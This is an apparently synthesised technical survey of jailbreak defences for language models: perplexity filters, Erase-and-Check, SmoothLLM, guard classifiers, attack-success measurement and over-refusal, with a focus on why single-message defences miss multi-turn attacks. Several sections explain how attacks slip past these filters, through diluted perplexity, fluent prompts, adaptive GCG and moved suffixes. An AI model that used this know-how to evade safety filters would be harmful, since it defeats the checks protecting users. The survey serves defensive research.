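# Defences against single-turn jailbreaks and how they hold up over several turns

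## Jailbreaks, the points where a defence can act, and how success is counted

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Since 2023 researchers have published many defences against jailbreaks. A large group of them leave the model they defend, called the protected model, unchanged and add something around it, such as a filter on the user's input, an intervention while the model generates its answer, or a second model that checks the answer. Researchers tested nearly all of these defences on single-message attacks, but an attacker can also spread a harmful aim over many messages. Whether a defence still works against such an attack depends largely on what it reads and when.

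### Safety training and its gaps

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. In safety training, which teaches the model to refuse, people or other AI systems compare its answers, and the developer adjusts its weights to make the preferred answers more probable. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer generally stays in the model.

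Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why an adversarial input can get past this training. One is competing objectives. The model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse, and an input can set these objectives against each other so that refusal becomes the less likely outcome. The other is mismatched generalisation. The first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand some inputs that it hasn't learned to refuse. The researchers' attacks based on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of their test prompts against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both models of early 2023. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

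*Jailbroken* also warns that if any add-on defence is less capable than the model it protects, an attacker can use an ability that the model has and the defence lacks.

### The attack of July 2023

Until mid-2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, testing scenarios and sharing the ones that worked. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the process with a search algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG looks for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes the model likely to comply when added to a harmful request. Strings optimised on small open models also worked on commercial systems whose weights the team had never seen. At least one of a handful of strings worked for 86.6% of 388 harmful requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

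Those figures are out of date. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen attacks on ten models. The average success rate was 59.2% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 23.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Progress was uneven, though, and the average against Qwen3-235B, also from 2025, was 61.8%. The gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude was much wider for an automated attack guided by output probabilities (95% and 5%) than for an attack spread over several messages (70% and 35.5%).

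GCG also shaped work on defences. It gave defenders an attack they could rerun, a list of test requests, and an obvious weakness to target, since its strings look nothing like ordinary language. Filters for odd text and methods that erase or garble parts of a prompt appeared before the end of 2023, and they worked on single messages. Zou and colleagues were doubtful about such defences. Researchers had studied adversarial inputs in image recognition for about a decade, but the defences there used a lot of computing, made models worse at their ordinary work and stopped only a narrowly defined class of attack, so hardly anyone deployed them.

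### One request on its way through a chat system

When a user sends a message, the operator's software joins it to the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and to the earlier messages and answers, and hands the protected model the whole as one text. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, write a conversation as a sequence

$$\tau = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \dots, q_T, r_T).$$

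In the simplest case, $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ is the model's reply. The model draws each reply from a probability distribution $\pi(r_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_t)$ is the history through the newest message. In a single-turn exchange ($T = 1$), the history is just the user's message. From the second turn on, the protected model works from all of $h_t$, but many defences read only $q_t$.

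An input filter can block a message before it reaches the model. Prompt rewriting acts at the same point, but passes the message on, either altered or with protective text around it. Both use only the request, because the model has not yet answered.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A decoding-time defence shifts these probabilities or stops the answer during this process. It needs access to the model's internals, which operators who rent a model through someone else's interface often lack.

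Once the answer is complete, an aligner model can read it with the question and write a corrected answer. A guard classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can act either at this point or before generation.

| Defence | When it acts | What it usually reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Before generation | The latest message | Block the message |
| Prompt rewriting | Before generation | The latest message | Alter the message or add protective text |
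| Decoding-time defence | During generation | Token probabilities, which depend on the full history, and the answer so far | Shift the probabilities or stop the answer |
| Aligner model | After generation | The latest question and the draft answer | Write a corrected answer |
| Guard classifier | Before or after generation | A prompt, an answer or a whole exchange | Label it, so that the software can block it |

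Some defences fit more than one stage. Xu and colleagues, who sort twenty defences by stage, list the guard classifier Llama Guard as an input filter, although it can also label answers. The third column describes common practice, which a designer can change. For example, an operator can pass the whole history to a guard classifier, but this costs more, and the classifier may not have been trained on long conversations.

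All five kinds leave the protected model's weights unchanged. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes system-level defences, which are added on top of a model, from model-level defences, which alter the model itself. Model-level defences include further safety training and retraining methods such as circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. *HarmBench* also counts system prompts as model-level, which is debatable because they don't change the weights. Retraining adds little or no computation to each request, but the developer needs access to the weights and has to repeat the process for every model. Developers can move many add-ons from one model to another.

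### An aim that no single message contains

A single-turn attack uses one user message, while a multi-turn attack uses several in one conversation, each of which may look harmless. A token-level attack, such as GCG, adds a machine-optimised and usually unreadable string to a request, whereas a fluent attack conveys its harmful aim in ordinary language. In Xu and colleagues' catalogue, every multi-turn attack manipulates the wording of whole prompts rather than individual tokens, so a filter that looks for odd strings would not detect them.

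Suppose an office assistant built on a language model must not reveal where a colleague's surprise party will take place. The colleague asks which nearby restaurants can seat forty people, then which of those have a garden, and then which of those are closed to the public on Friday evening. Anyone in the office might send any of these messages, and each answer is a short list of restaurants, but the last list names only the party's venue.

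Someone who wants dinner on Friday could end a conversation with the same question. A defence that reads only the latest message must treat the two people alike, so it either lets the colleague find her party or refuses to answer the diner. Training the filter better does not help, because its input lacks the information that separates the two cases. Reading the last answer hardly helps either, since it is just the name of a restaurant.

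Testers usually count an attack as successful only if at least one answer is harmful on its face, so a defence that checks answers has a chance to stop the attack that a prompt filter does not. Xu and colleagues suggest another reason why multi-turn attacks work: safety training data consist mainly of short, single-turn exchanges. That would make long conversations a case of mismatched generalisation.

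### Attack success rate and the judge

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it, for a harmful behaviour $y$ and attack inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is the judge, the person or model that decides whether the answer counts as a successful jailbreak (1) or not (0).

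This gives the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published figures instead give the share of harmful goals that the attacker reaches at least once. The two can differ widely. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They took the number 392 from a published comparison that used the best of 392 answers per goal for one attack but a single answer per goal for GCG. In the GCG paper, one string reached 47.4% against GPT-3.5, and the 86.6% came from counting a goal as reached if any string worked. Multi-turn tests can cause the same confusion, because a conversation of ten messages gives the attacker ten answers. Comparing it with one single-turn prompt is partly a comparison of ten tries with one.

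Judges can also be unreliable. Some early studies searched answers for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with this method, changing only the permitted length of the answer could change ASR by up to 30%. They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens. They also tested candidate judges on difficult cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, or a random harmless paragraph. Many of the judges then in use failed these tests.

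Language models now do most of the judging, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) casts doubt on their reliability. Its audit compared four automated judges with human labels on answers from four open-weight models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. One judge, for example, scored 45% on direct requests to one model and 58% on direct requests to another. Agreement among several judges was not a reliable sign that they were right. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the figures understate how well judges do on plain refusals, but they do apply to the answers that decide an ASR.

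Judge error can also create a difference between two systems where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Let $\alpha$ be 50% for two systems and let the judge be right 80% of the time on each. If it flags 76% of the harmful and 16% of the harmless answers from one system, the measured ASR is 46%. With 90% and 30% on the other system, it is 60%. A model with and without a defence is such a pair, above all when the defence changes the style of the answers.

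The harmful goals come from fixed test sets. Zou and colleagues introduced AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, and 100 of the text behaviours come with a passage of context. The quality of such lists varies. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" prompts in another published set and found only one where answering would clearly break the provider's policy.

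### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, which is the refusing or blocking of harmless requests. Superficial cues, such as a word that also occurs in dangerous requests, often trigger it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that add-on detectors have the same problem. Yet of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues compared, 20 measured attacks by ASR alone.

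An invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose a model is tested on 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless requests that merely sound risky. Without a defence, it gives harmful answers to 40 of the goals and refuses 10 of the harmless requests. Suppose the defence then tosses a coin for each prompt and blocks the prompt on tails. On average, it stops 20 of the 40 successful attacks, so ASR falls from 40% to 20%. Xu and colleagues define the defence success rate as the relative fall in ASR, which here is 50%. But the coin also blocks 45 of the 90 harmless requests that the model used to answer, which raises over-refusal from 10% to 55%. The defence blocks harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate, so it does not distinguish between them. A filter that also cut ASR to 20% but blocked only two of those 90 harmless requests would have the same defence success rate, with an over-refusal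 rate of 12%.

Measured over-refusal depends on which harmless requests a test includes. JailbreakBench, another test set, pairs its harmful prompts with clearly benign ones, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes. XSTest is harder because its safe questions resemble unsafe ones; *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) cites a request for a murder plot for a novel. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add protective text to the prompt, and both refused under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, the undefended model refused 12.22%, and the two defences raised this by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. The tests used diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right, so the exact figures may not carry over to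 ordinary chatbots. Some newer work, such as *TERM* (2026), plots defence success against over-refusal in one chart, which would make it easy to spot a defence that refuses by coin toss. However, XSTest consists of single questions. A defence that reads whole conversations needs an equivalent test with long, harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

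## Filtering prompts by their statistics and by erasure (2023)

A filter can exploit both the odd string in a GCG prompt and the request beside it, which is usually blunt enough to recognise once the string is gone. Within two months of the attack's publication, researchers had built defences based on each of these features. A perplexity filter scores how odd a prompt is and blocks the oddest ones. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the prompt and tests whether a harmful request remains.

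### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a reference language model, which need not be the protected model. The reference model reads the prompt from left to right and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

A token's loss is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. It is close to zero when the model gave the token a probability near one, and large when that probability was near zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

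Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts they had generated with the GCG code. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and the threshold that worked best was 997. The low-scoring prompts were starting points of the search and did not work as attacks in their tests, so it matters less that a filter would miss them.

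A threshold of this kind also blocks some harmless prompts. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example, again with GPT-2. "This film is good" scores 137, but "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. In a text this short, one typo is enough to raise the average past the threshold.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced such false alarms by training a classifier, built from decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Length helps because the same perplexity can come from one typo in a four-word message or from a long run of gibberish. The F2 score, which weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, rose from 87.2% with the plain threshold to 94.2% with the classifier.

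Their test set also included 23 human-written jailbreaks, and the classifier missed all of them. Without those prompts, its F2 score was 99.1%. Alon and Kamfonas therefore did not claim that the method works on human-written attacks.

The figure of 1,000 is also specific to GPT-2. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexity values from different language models are not comparable, so an operator who changes the reference model has to find a new threshold.

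### Dilution and windowed scores

Because perplexity depends on an average, a long prompt can hide an odd string. Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens with a loss of 3 each, followed by 20 odd tokens with a loss of 8 each. The average loss is 5.5, and the perplexity is $e^{5.5}$, or about 245. The ordinary part alone would score about 20, so the string stands out. (Real GCG strings are often odder than this. To push the 40-token prompt over 1,000, the odd tokens would need an average loss of about 10.8.)

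Now put the same 20 odd tokens after 200 ordinary ones:

$$\exp\left(\frac{200\cdot 3 + 20\cdot 8}{220}\right) \approx e^{3.45} \approx 32.$$

The string is as odd as before, but the prompt now scores far below the harmless sentence about the film. A threshold low enough to catch this prompt would also block much ordinary text.

Scoring the prompt in short windows avoids the problem. A window that lies wholly inside the string has an average loss of 8 and a perplexity of about 2,980, however long the rest of the prompt is. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that splits the prompt into consecutive chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk scores too high. A sliding window does the same with overlapping chunks. A string of 20 tokens always fills at least one chunk completely. A string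 of ten may straddle two chunks, with five of its tokens in each, and in the example above each chunk would then have a perplexity of about 245 instead of 2,980.

Jain and colleagues computed perplexity with the protected model itself and set the filter's threshold at the highest score of any harmful request in AdvBench. All of those requests therefore pass the filter when no adversarial string is attached. The filter detects unusual text, so the protected model must still refuse harmful requests written in plain language.

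On five open models of 2023, the filter that scored whole prompts let through at most 1% of GCG prompts, and the windowed filter let through none. But the whole-prompt filter also blocked an average of 6.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, and the windowed filter blocked an average of 8.9%, reaching 16% with one of the models. Jain and colleagues called this "heavy-handed" and thought that losing about one harmless query in ten would be untenable. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence, or using the flags to identify malicious users, instead of discarding the prompts.

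They also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. This version of GCG searched for strings that were both effective and low in perplexity. With a moderate emphasis on low perplexity, the strings almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more emphasis, they worked less well than a harmful request with no string. Shorter strings did better, and at one length 32% passed the windowed filter.

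Jain and colleagues attributed the filter's resistance to the weakness of the search methods then available for text. By the end of 2023, other researchers had published better automated attacks that produce natural-looking text, which can get past perplexity filters, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The later paper *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* refines the measurement by scoring each token separately and using its neighbours to judge whether it belongs to an odd string. This keeps ordinary text from diluting the string's score, but the method still relies on the string being odd.

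A perplexity filter can therefore detect an attack only if it contains a stretch of improbable text long enough to move the score. Fluent attacks lack such a stretch. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried a perplexity filter on fluent prompts for six newer models, and it flagged none of 3,000 test records.

### Erase-and-Check in suffix mode

Kumar and colleagues used the other weakness of GCG prompts, the plain request next to the string. Their method, Erase-and-Check, needs a safety filter, meaning any program that labels a text harmful or harmless, and runs it on many shortened versions of the same prompt. The simplest mode assumes that the attacker has added the string at the end, as GCG does. It works as follows:

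1. The operator chooses a maximum erase length $d$, for example 20 tokens.
2. The safety filter labels the complete prompt.
3. The procedure deletes the last token and runs the filter again, then deletes the last two tokens, and so on up to the last $d$.
4. If the filter labels any of these $d+1$ versions harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt. Otherwise the prompt passes.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a harmful request followed by a six-token string, with $d = 10$. The first five shortened versions still contain part of the string. The sixth is the original request, which the filter can recognise. The last four are also missing the end of the request.

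The deletions are necessary because an attacker can fool the safety filter too. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack one of their own filters, and 12 added tokens were enough to make the filter label every harmful prompt harmless.

### The certificate

The procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee, which its designers call a safety certificate. Let $P$ be a harmful request drawn from some set $\mathcal{H}$, and let $\alpha$ be the added string, with a length of $|\alpha|$ tokens. Write $h(P) = 1$ if the safety filter labels $P$ harmful and 0 if it does not, and write $\mathrm{EC}$ for the verdict of the whole procedure. Then

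$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\mathrm{EC}(P+\alpha)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[h(P)\big] \qquad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ with } |\alpha| \le d.$$

In words, the procedure catches the requests with a string attached at least as often as the filter catches them without one.

The proof uses the fact that deleting the last $|\alpha|$ tokens of $P+\alpha$ leaves $P$. Since $|\alpha|$ is at most $d$, $P$ is one of the versions that the procedure checks. If the filter labels $P$ harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt, no matter how the filter labels the other versions. The argument also holds for a filter whose answers are partly random, with probabilities in place of fixed labels.

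The proof does not depend on the content of the string, so the guarantee covers every possible string, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Nobody could test them all, because their number grows exponentially with their length. For the same reason, researchers can measure the guaranteed detection rate, or certified accuracy, without an attack, by running the filter on harmful requests with no string added.

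Kumar and colleagues did this with two filters. One was Llama 2, a general chat model from 2023, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". Its certified accuracy was 92% on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench's released file. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they had trained to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. Pratap and colleagues cite 99% for this filter, probably from an earlier version of Kumar and colleagues' paper, while the February 2025 version gives 100%. The difference is hardly meaningful, because the 100% comes from 120 requests held out of training. Even with no misses in 120, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5% at the 95% confidence level.

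These percentages apply only to requests like those in the test set. AdvBench consists of direct commands, about 16 tokens long on average, and a filter that recognises them may do worse on longer or less explicit requests. The guarantee also does not apply if the attacker changes the request itself, because deleting tokens then no longer restores $P$. Kumar and colleagues list such changes as a problem for future work.

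### One vote is enough

Certified defences in image recognition often classify many noisy copies of an input and take a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues show that majority voting would do worse than Erase-and-Check against an added string. Most of the shortened versions may still contain enough of the string to fool the filter, and a majority vote can certify strings of at most $d/2$ tokens. With $d = 20$, that is ten tokens, half the length of a standard GCG string. Erase-and-Check can act on a single harmful label because attackers try to make harmful prompts look harmless, and hardly anyone would disguise a harmless prompt as a harmful one to get it blocked.

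The drawback is that a single mistaken label is also enough to block a harmless prompt. With $d = 20$ the filter checks 21 versions. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. If its errors on the 21 versions were independent, the share of harmless prompts blocked would be

$$1 - 0.99^{21} \approx 19\%.$$

Neighbouring versions differ by only one token, so a filter that labels one correctly will usually label the next correctly too, and its errors are not independent. If the filter always gave all 21 versions the same label, the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. The actual rate lies between 1% and the rate for independent errors, since a cut can change how a text reads. "How do I kill a process that has frozen my laptop?" is harmless, but a version that ends after "kill" looks more suspicious.

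To guard against this, Kumar and colleagues included shortened harmless prompts, labelled as safe, in DistilBERT's training data and instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a text was too short or incomplete. With $d = 20$, the procedure then blocked about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT.

Those rates would probably be worse on real traffic. ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts, on topics such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie, and they contain little that a filter could mistake for harm, so XSTest would be a harder test. The prompts also average only about 15 tokens, so a typical one does not have 20 tokens to delete. With a longer prompt, the filter would check all 21 versions and could wrongly flag any of them.

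### Strings in other places

An attacker who knows that the procedure deletes from the end can put the string elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe two more general modes. In insertion mode, the procedure tries deleting each block of up to $d$ neighbouring tokens. In infusion mode, it tries deleting each set of up to $d$ tokens, whether or not they are neighbours. The proof is the same in each case, because one of the deletions removes exactly the added tokens and leaves the original request.

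The number of deletions grows quickly. The last column of the table gives the number for a 35-token prompt, such as a 15-token request with a 20-token string.

| Mode | Where the added tokens may be | Growth for a prompt of $n$ tokens | Deletions for $n = 35$, $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | $d$ | 20 |
| Insertion | In one block anywhere | $n \times d$ | 510 |
| Infusion | Scattered anywhere | $n^d$ | About 29 billion |

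Insertion mode was still practical with the small filter, DistilBERT, which needed about 0.3 seconds per harmless prompt on one data-centre graphics processor and labelled 98.3% of these prompts correctly. With Llama 2, accuracy and speed deteriorated beyond $d = 12$. If the attacker inserts two separate blocks, the number of deletions is roughly squared. In infusion mode, even DistilBERT took 4.6 seconds per prompt for up to four deleted tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. These running times limit the certificate to very short additions, although Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens in this way.

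Kumar and colleagues also tested faster variants that give up the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, and it detected over 90% of GCG prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. Because a sample of that size includes the exact original request only about 30% of the time, the filter must often have flagged a similar version, such as the request with part of the attack string still attached. Another variant repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the remaining text look most harmful to the classifier, and it detected over 94% after nine rounds. The attack strings in these tests were optimised against the classifier alone, and an attack optimised against both the classifier and the deletions might do better.

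In every mode, Erase-and-Check relies on the prompt being a harmful request that the filter can recognise, plus at most $d$ tokens added where the mode allows. A fluent attack usually cannot be separated this way. The filter may still recognise the prompt as harmful, but then the deletions contribute nothing. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, the attack success rate was the same whether the procedure deleted a tenth of the prompt or half of it.

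### When the latest message does not contain the aim

The 2023 papers on these filters tested only single-prompt attacks, so any claim about how the filters handle a harmful aim spread over a conversation is an inference from how they work.

A perplexity filter applied only to the latest message would not flag the office worker's questions about restaurants, but it might have trouble with harmless follow-ups. Alon and Kamfonas included messages from 3,000 conversations with GPT-4 in their harmless data, and for some one-word messages, such as "continue" and "yes", the perplexity calculation returned no valid number. They note that these messages make sense only in context. Scoring the whole conversation would probably make such follow-ups less improbable and so reduce false alarms. It would not make the attack easier to detect, because a fluent conversation has no improbable passage that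 even a windowed filter could flag.

Erase-and-Check's certificate guarantees nothing in this case. The theorem compares the procedure with the filter's verdict on $P$. Here $P$ is the latest message, which is harmless by itself, so an accurate filter gives $h(P) = 0$, and the theorem guarantees only that the procedure blocks the message with a probability of at least zero. Deleting text from the message cannot fix this, because the missing information is in the earlier turns.

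An operator could run the procedure on the full conversation. That should catch a user who makes a harmful request in plain words and then adds a little unrelated text, because deleting the added text leaves the original request. It would not catch the office worker, who never mentions a party, so no deletion can turn the three questions into a request for its location. The number of filter runs would also rise steeply. In insertion mode, a conversation of 1,000 tokens with $d = 300$ requires about 255,000 runs for each new message, and any of them could wrongly block a harmless user.

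## Perturbing and rewriting prompts (2023 to 2026)

Perplexity filters and Erase-and-Check only decide whether a prompt may pass. Other defences alter the prompt and have the protected model answer the altered version. They rely on the fact that a few typing errors or a change of wording may stop an attack from working but usually leave an ordinary question understandable. The alterations range from random characters to a complete rewrite by a language model.

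### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) showed that GCG strings are fragile. Randomly changing characters in strings that GCG had optimised against the open chat models Vicuna and Llama 2 cut the attack success rate by at least half at nearly every setting. For some kinds of change, the rate fell below 1% once 10% of the string's characters had been altered.

The defence they built on this finding works as follows:

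1. The software makes $N$ copies of the prompt, for example ten.
2. In each copy it alters $q$ percent of the characters at random. It can swap characters for random ones, insert extra ones, or overwrite a run of neighbouring characters (a "patch"). It alters the whole prompt, because it has no way of telling where an adversarial string might be.
3. The protected model answers every copy.
4. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
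5. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the software returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers.

SmoothLLM can return an answer labelled as a jailbreak because such an answer may be harmless. For the GCG tests, Robey and colleagues used a judge that only searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. It therefore gives a normal answer to a harmless question the same label as a harmful answer, and the user should receive the normal one. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that SmoothLLM, as defined, assumes a judge that recognises successful jailbreaks without error. An operator with such a judge could run it on a single answer to the original prompt and would not need the perturbed copies.

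### What the vote does to the odds

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy no longer works as an attack. If the copies are independent, the defence success probability (DSP) is the chance that at least half of the $N$ copies fail:

$$\mathrm{DSP} = \sum_{N/2 \,\le\, j \,\le\, N} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}\,\alpha^{j}.$$

Here $j$ is the number of copies that fail, so a tie counts in favour of the defence. (Pratap and colleagues call $\alpha$ an "escape" probability, which sounds like the attacker's chance, but in the original it is the chance that the attack fails.)

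With ten copies, the defence succeeds about 95% of the time when $\alpha = 0.7$, about 15% of the time when $\alpha = 0.3$, and in fewer than one case in 10,000 when $\alpha = 0.05$. Voting increases the advantage of whichever side is already ahead, so it helps an attacker whose prompt works on 70% of altered copies ($\alpha = 0.3$) to succeed in 85% of votes. Using 20 copies strengthens this effect, with the defence succeeding 98% of the time when $\alpha = 0.7$ and 5% of the time when $\alpha = 0.3$.

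Everything therefore depends on $\alpha$, and to calculate it Robey and colleagues make a simplifying assumption about the attack. Let $G$ be the harmful request and $S$ the string attached to it. The string is $k$-unstable if, for every string $S'$ of the same length,

$$[G;S'] \text{ fails as an attack} \iff d_H(S,S') \ge k,$$

where the Hamming distance $d_H$ is the number of positions at which the two strings differ. In words, the attack survives up to $k-1$ changed characters and fails at $k$.

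Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the string, and the software picks $M$ positions at random and fills each with a random character from an alphabet of $v$. A replacement can happen to match the original, so each one really changes its character with probability $r = 1 - 1/v$. Then

$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)} \frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}} \sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}\,r^{j}(1-r)^{i-j}.$$

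The fraction is the chance that exactly $i$ of the $M$ positions fall inside the string. The inner sum is the chance that at least $k$ of those $i$ characters actually change.

The paper prints $\binom{M}{i}$ where the formula above has $\binom{m_S}{i}$, and Pratap and colleagues repeat it. This looks like a mistake. If two of a prompt's four characters belong to the string and the software picks one position, it should hit the string half the time, but the printed formula gives a quarter. The difference does not affect the formula for the vote.

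The prompts that Robey and colleagues generated against Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the string. With these lengths, an alphabet of 100 characters and ten copies, the corrected formula gives the following values.

| Changes needed to break the attack ($k$) | $\alpha$, 5% altered | Defence success | $\alpha$, 10% altered | Defence success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | Almost 100% | Over 0.99 | Almost 100% |
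| 5 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.99 | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 0.01 | Almost 0% | 0.79 | 99% |

At 5%, the software picks only eight characters to alter, so it can break a string with $k = 8$ only if all eight are inside the string and all of them change. At 10%, it picks 16, and about nine of them are typically inside the string.

This guarantee is weaker than Erase-and-Check's certificate, which covers every added string up to a given length. SmoothLLM's formula covers only strings with a known $k$, and an operator does not know $k$ for an unseen attack. Real strings are also unlikely to have a sharp threshold, because the effect probably depends on which characters change as well as how many. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM. The formula also leaves out the effect of changes to the request $G$, although the software alters both the request and the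 string.

### SmoothLLM's original results and its costs

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of goals against Vicuna and on about half against Llama 2. With the swap version of SmoothLLM and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. For the paper's main chart, which also covers commercial models, Robey and colleagues tried 30 combinations of $N$ and $q$ and plotted the best result for each model. An operator has to choose the settings in advance, so the chart's figures are somewhat optimistic.

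A second comparison used the harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, with settings fixed at ten copies and 5% of characters altered. It included PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model writes fluent prompts for another and revises them. The table gives attack success rates in percent. It omits Llama 2, where neither attack exceeded 4% without a defence, and GCG against GPT-4, which succeeded 1% of the time without one.

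| Attack and model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 34 | 1 | 1 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 82 | 81 | 47 |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 76 | 15 | 12 |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 50 | 43 | 25 |

SmoothLLM did no better against GCG than a perplexity filter, which takes far less compute. It did do better than the filter against PAIR, and its designers knew of no earlier defence shown to work against that attack. Still, about half of the successful PAIR attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4 got through. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

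Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and SmoothLLM's random character changes and vote don't provide any. The team therefore optimised strings against a smoothed stand-in that does provide gradients, then used those strings on SmoothLLM. They worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. This is evidence that one way of adapting GCG doesn't help, but we can't infer much from it about fluent attacks, which don't need gradients.

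Ten copies require ten answers from the protected model. Robey and colleagues argue that this is a small number compared with the roughly 256,000 queries that GCG makes to produce one string. The comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker can reuse a string, while the operator must generate extra answers to every message from every user. Waiting times grew much less than the number of answers. On one data-centre processor, a swap-protected answer from Vicuna took 3.7 seconds with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten, presumably because the copies ran in parallel. Even two copies with 10% of characters swapped reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%, since a tie counts for the defence and one refusal out of two is therefore enough.

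The alterations also make harmless questions harder to read. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without a defence. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, it scored 70.3% with patches and 64.3% with swaps. Swaps worked best against GCG but removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. Robey and colleagues tried a variant that uses the altered copies for the vote and then answers the original prompt. It matched the undefended model on a test of instruction-following and protected about as well as the standard defence.

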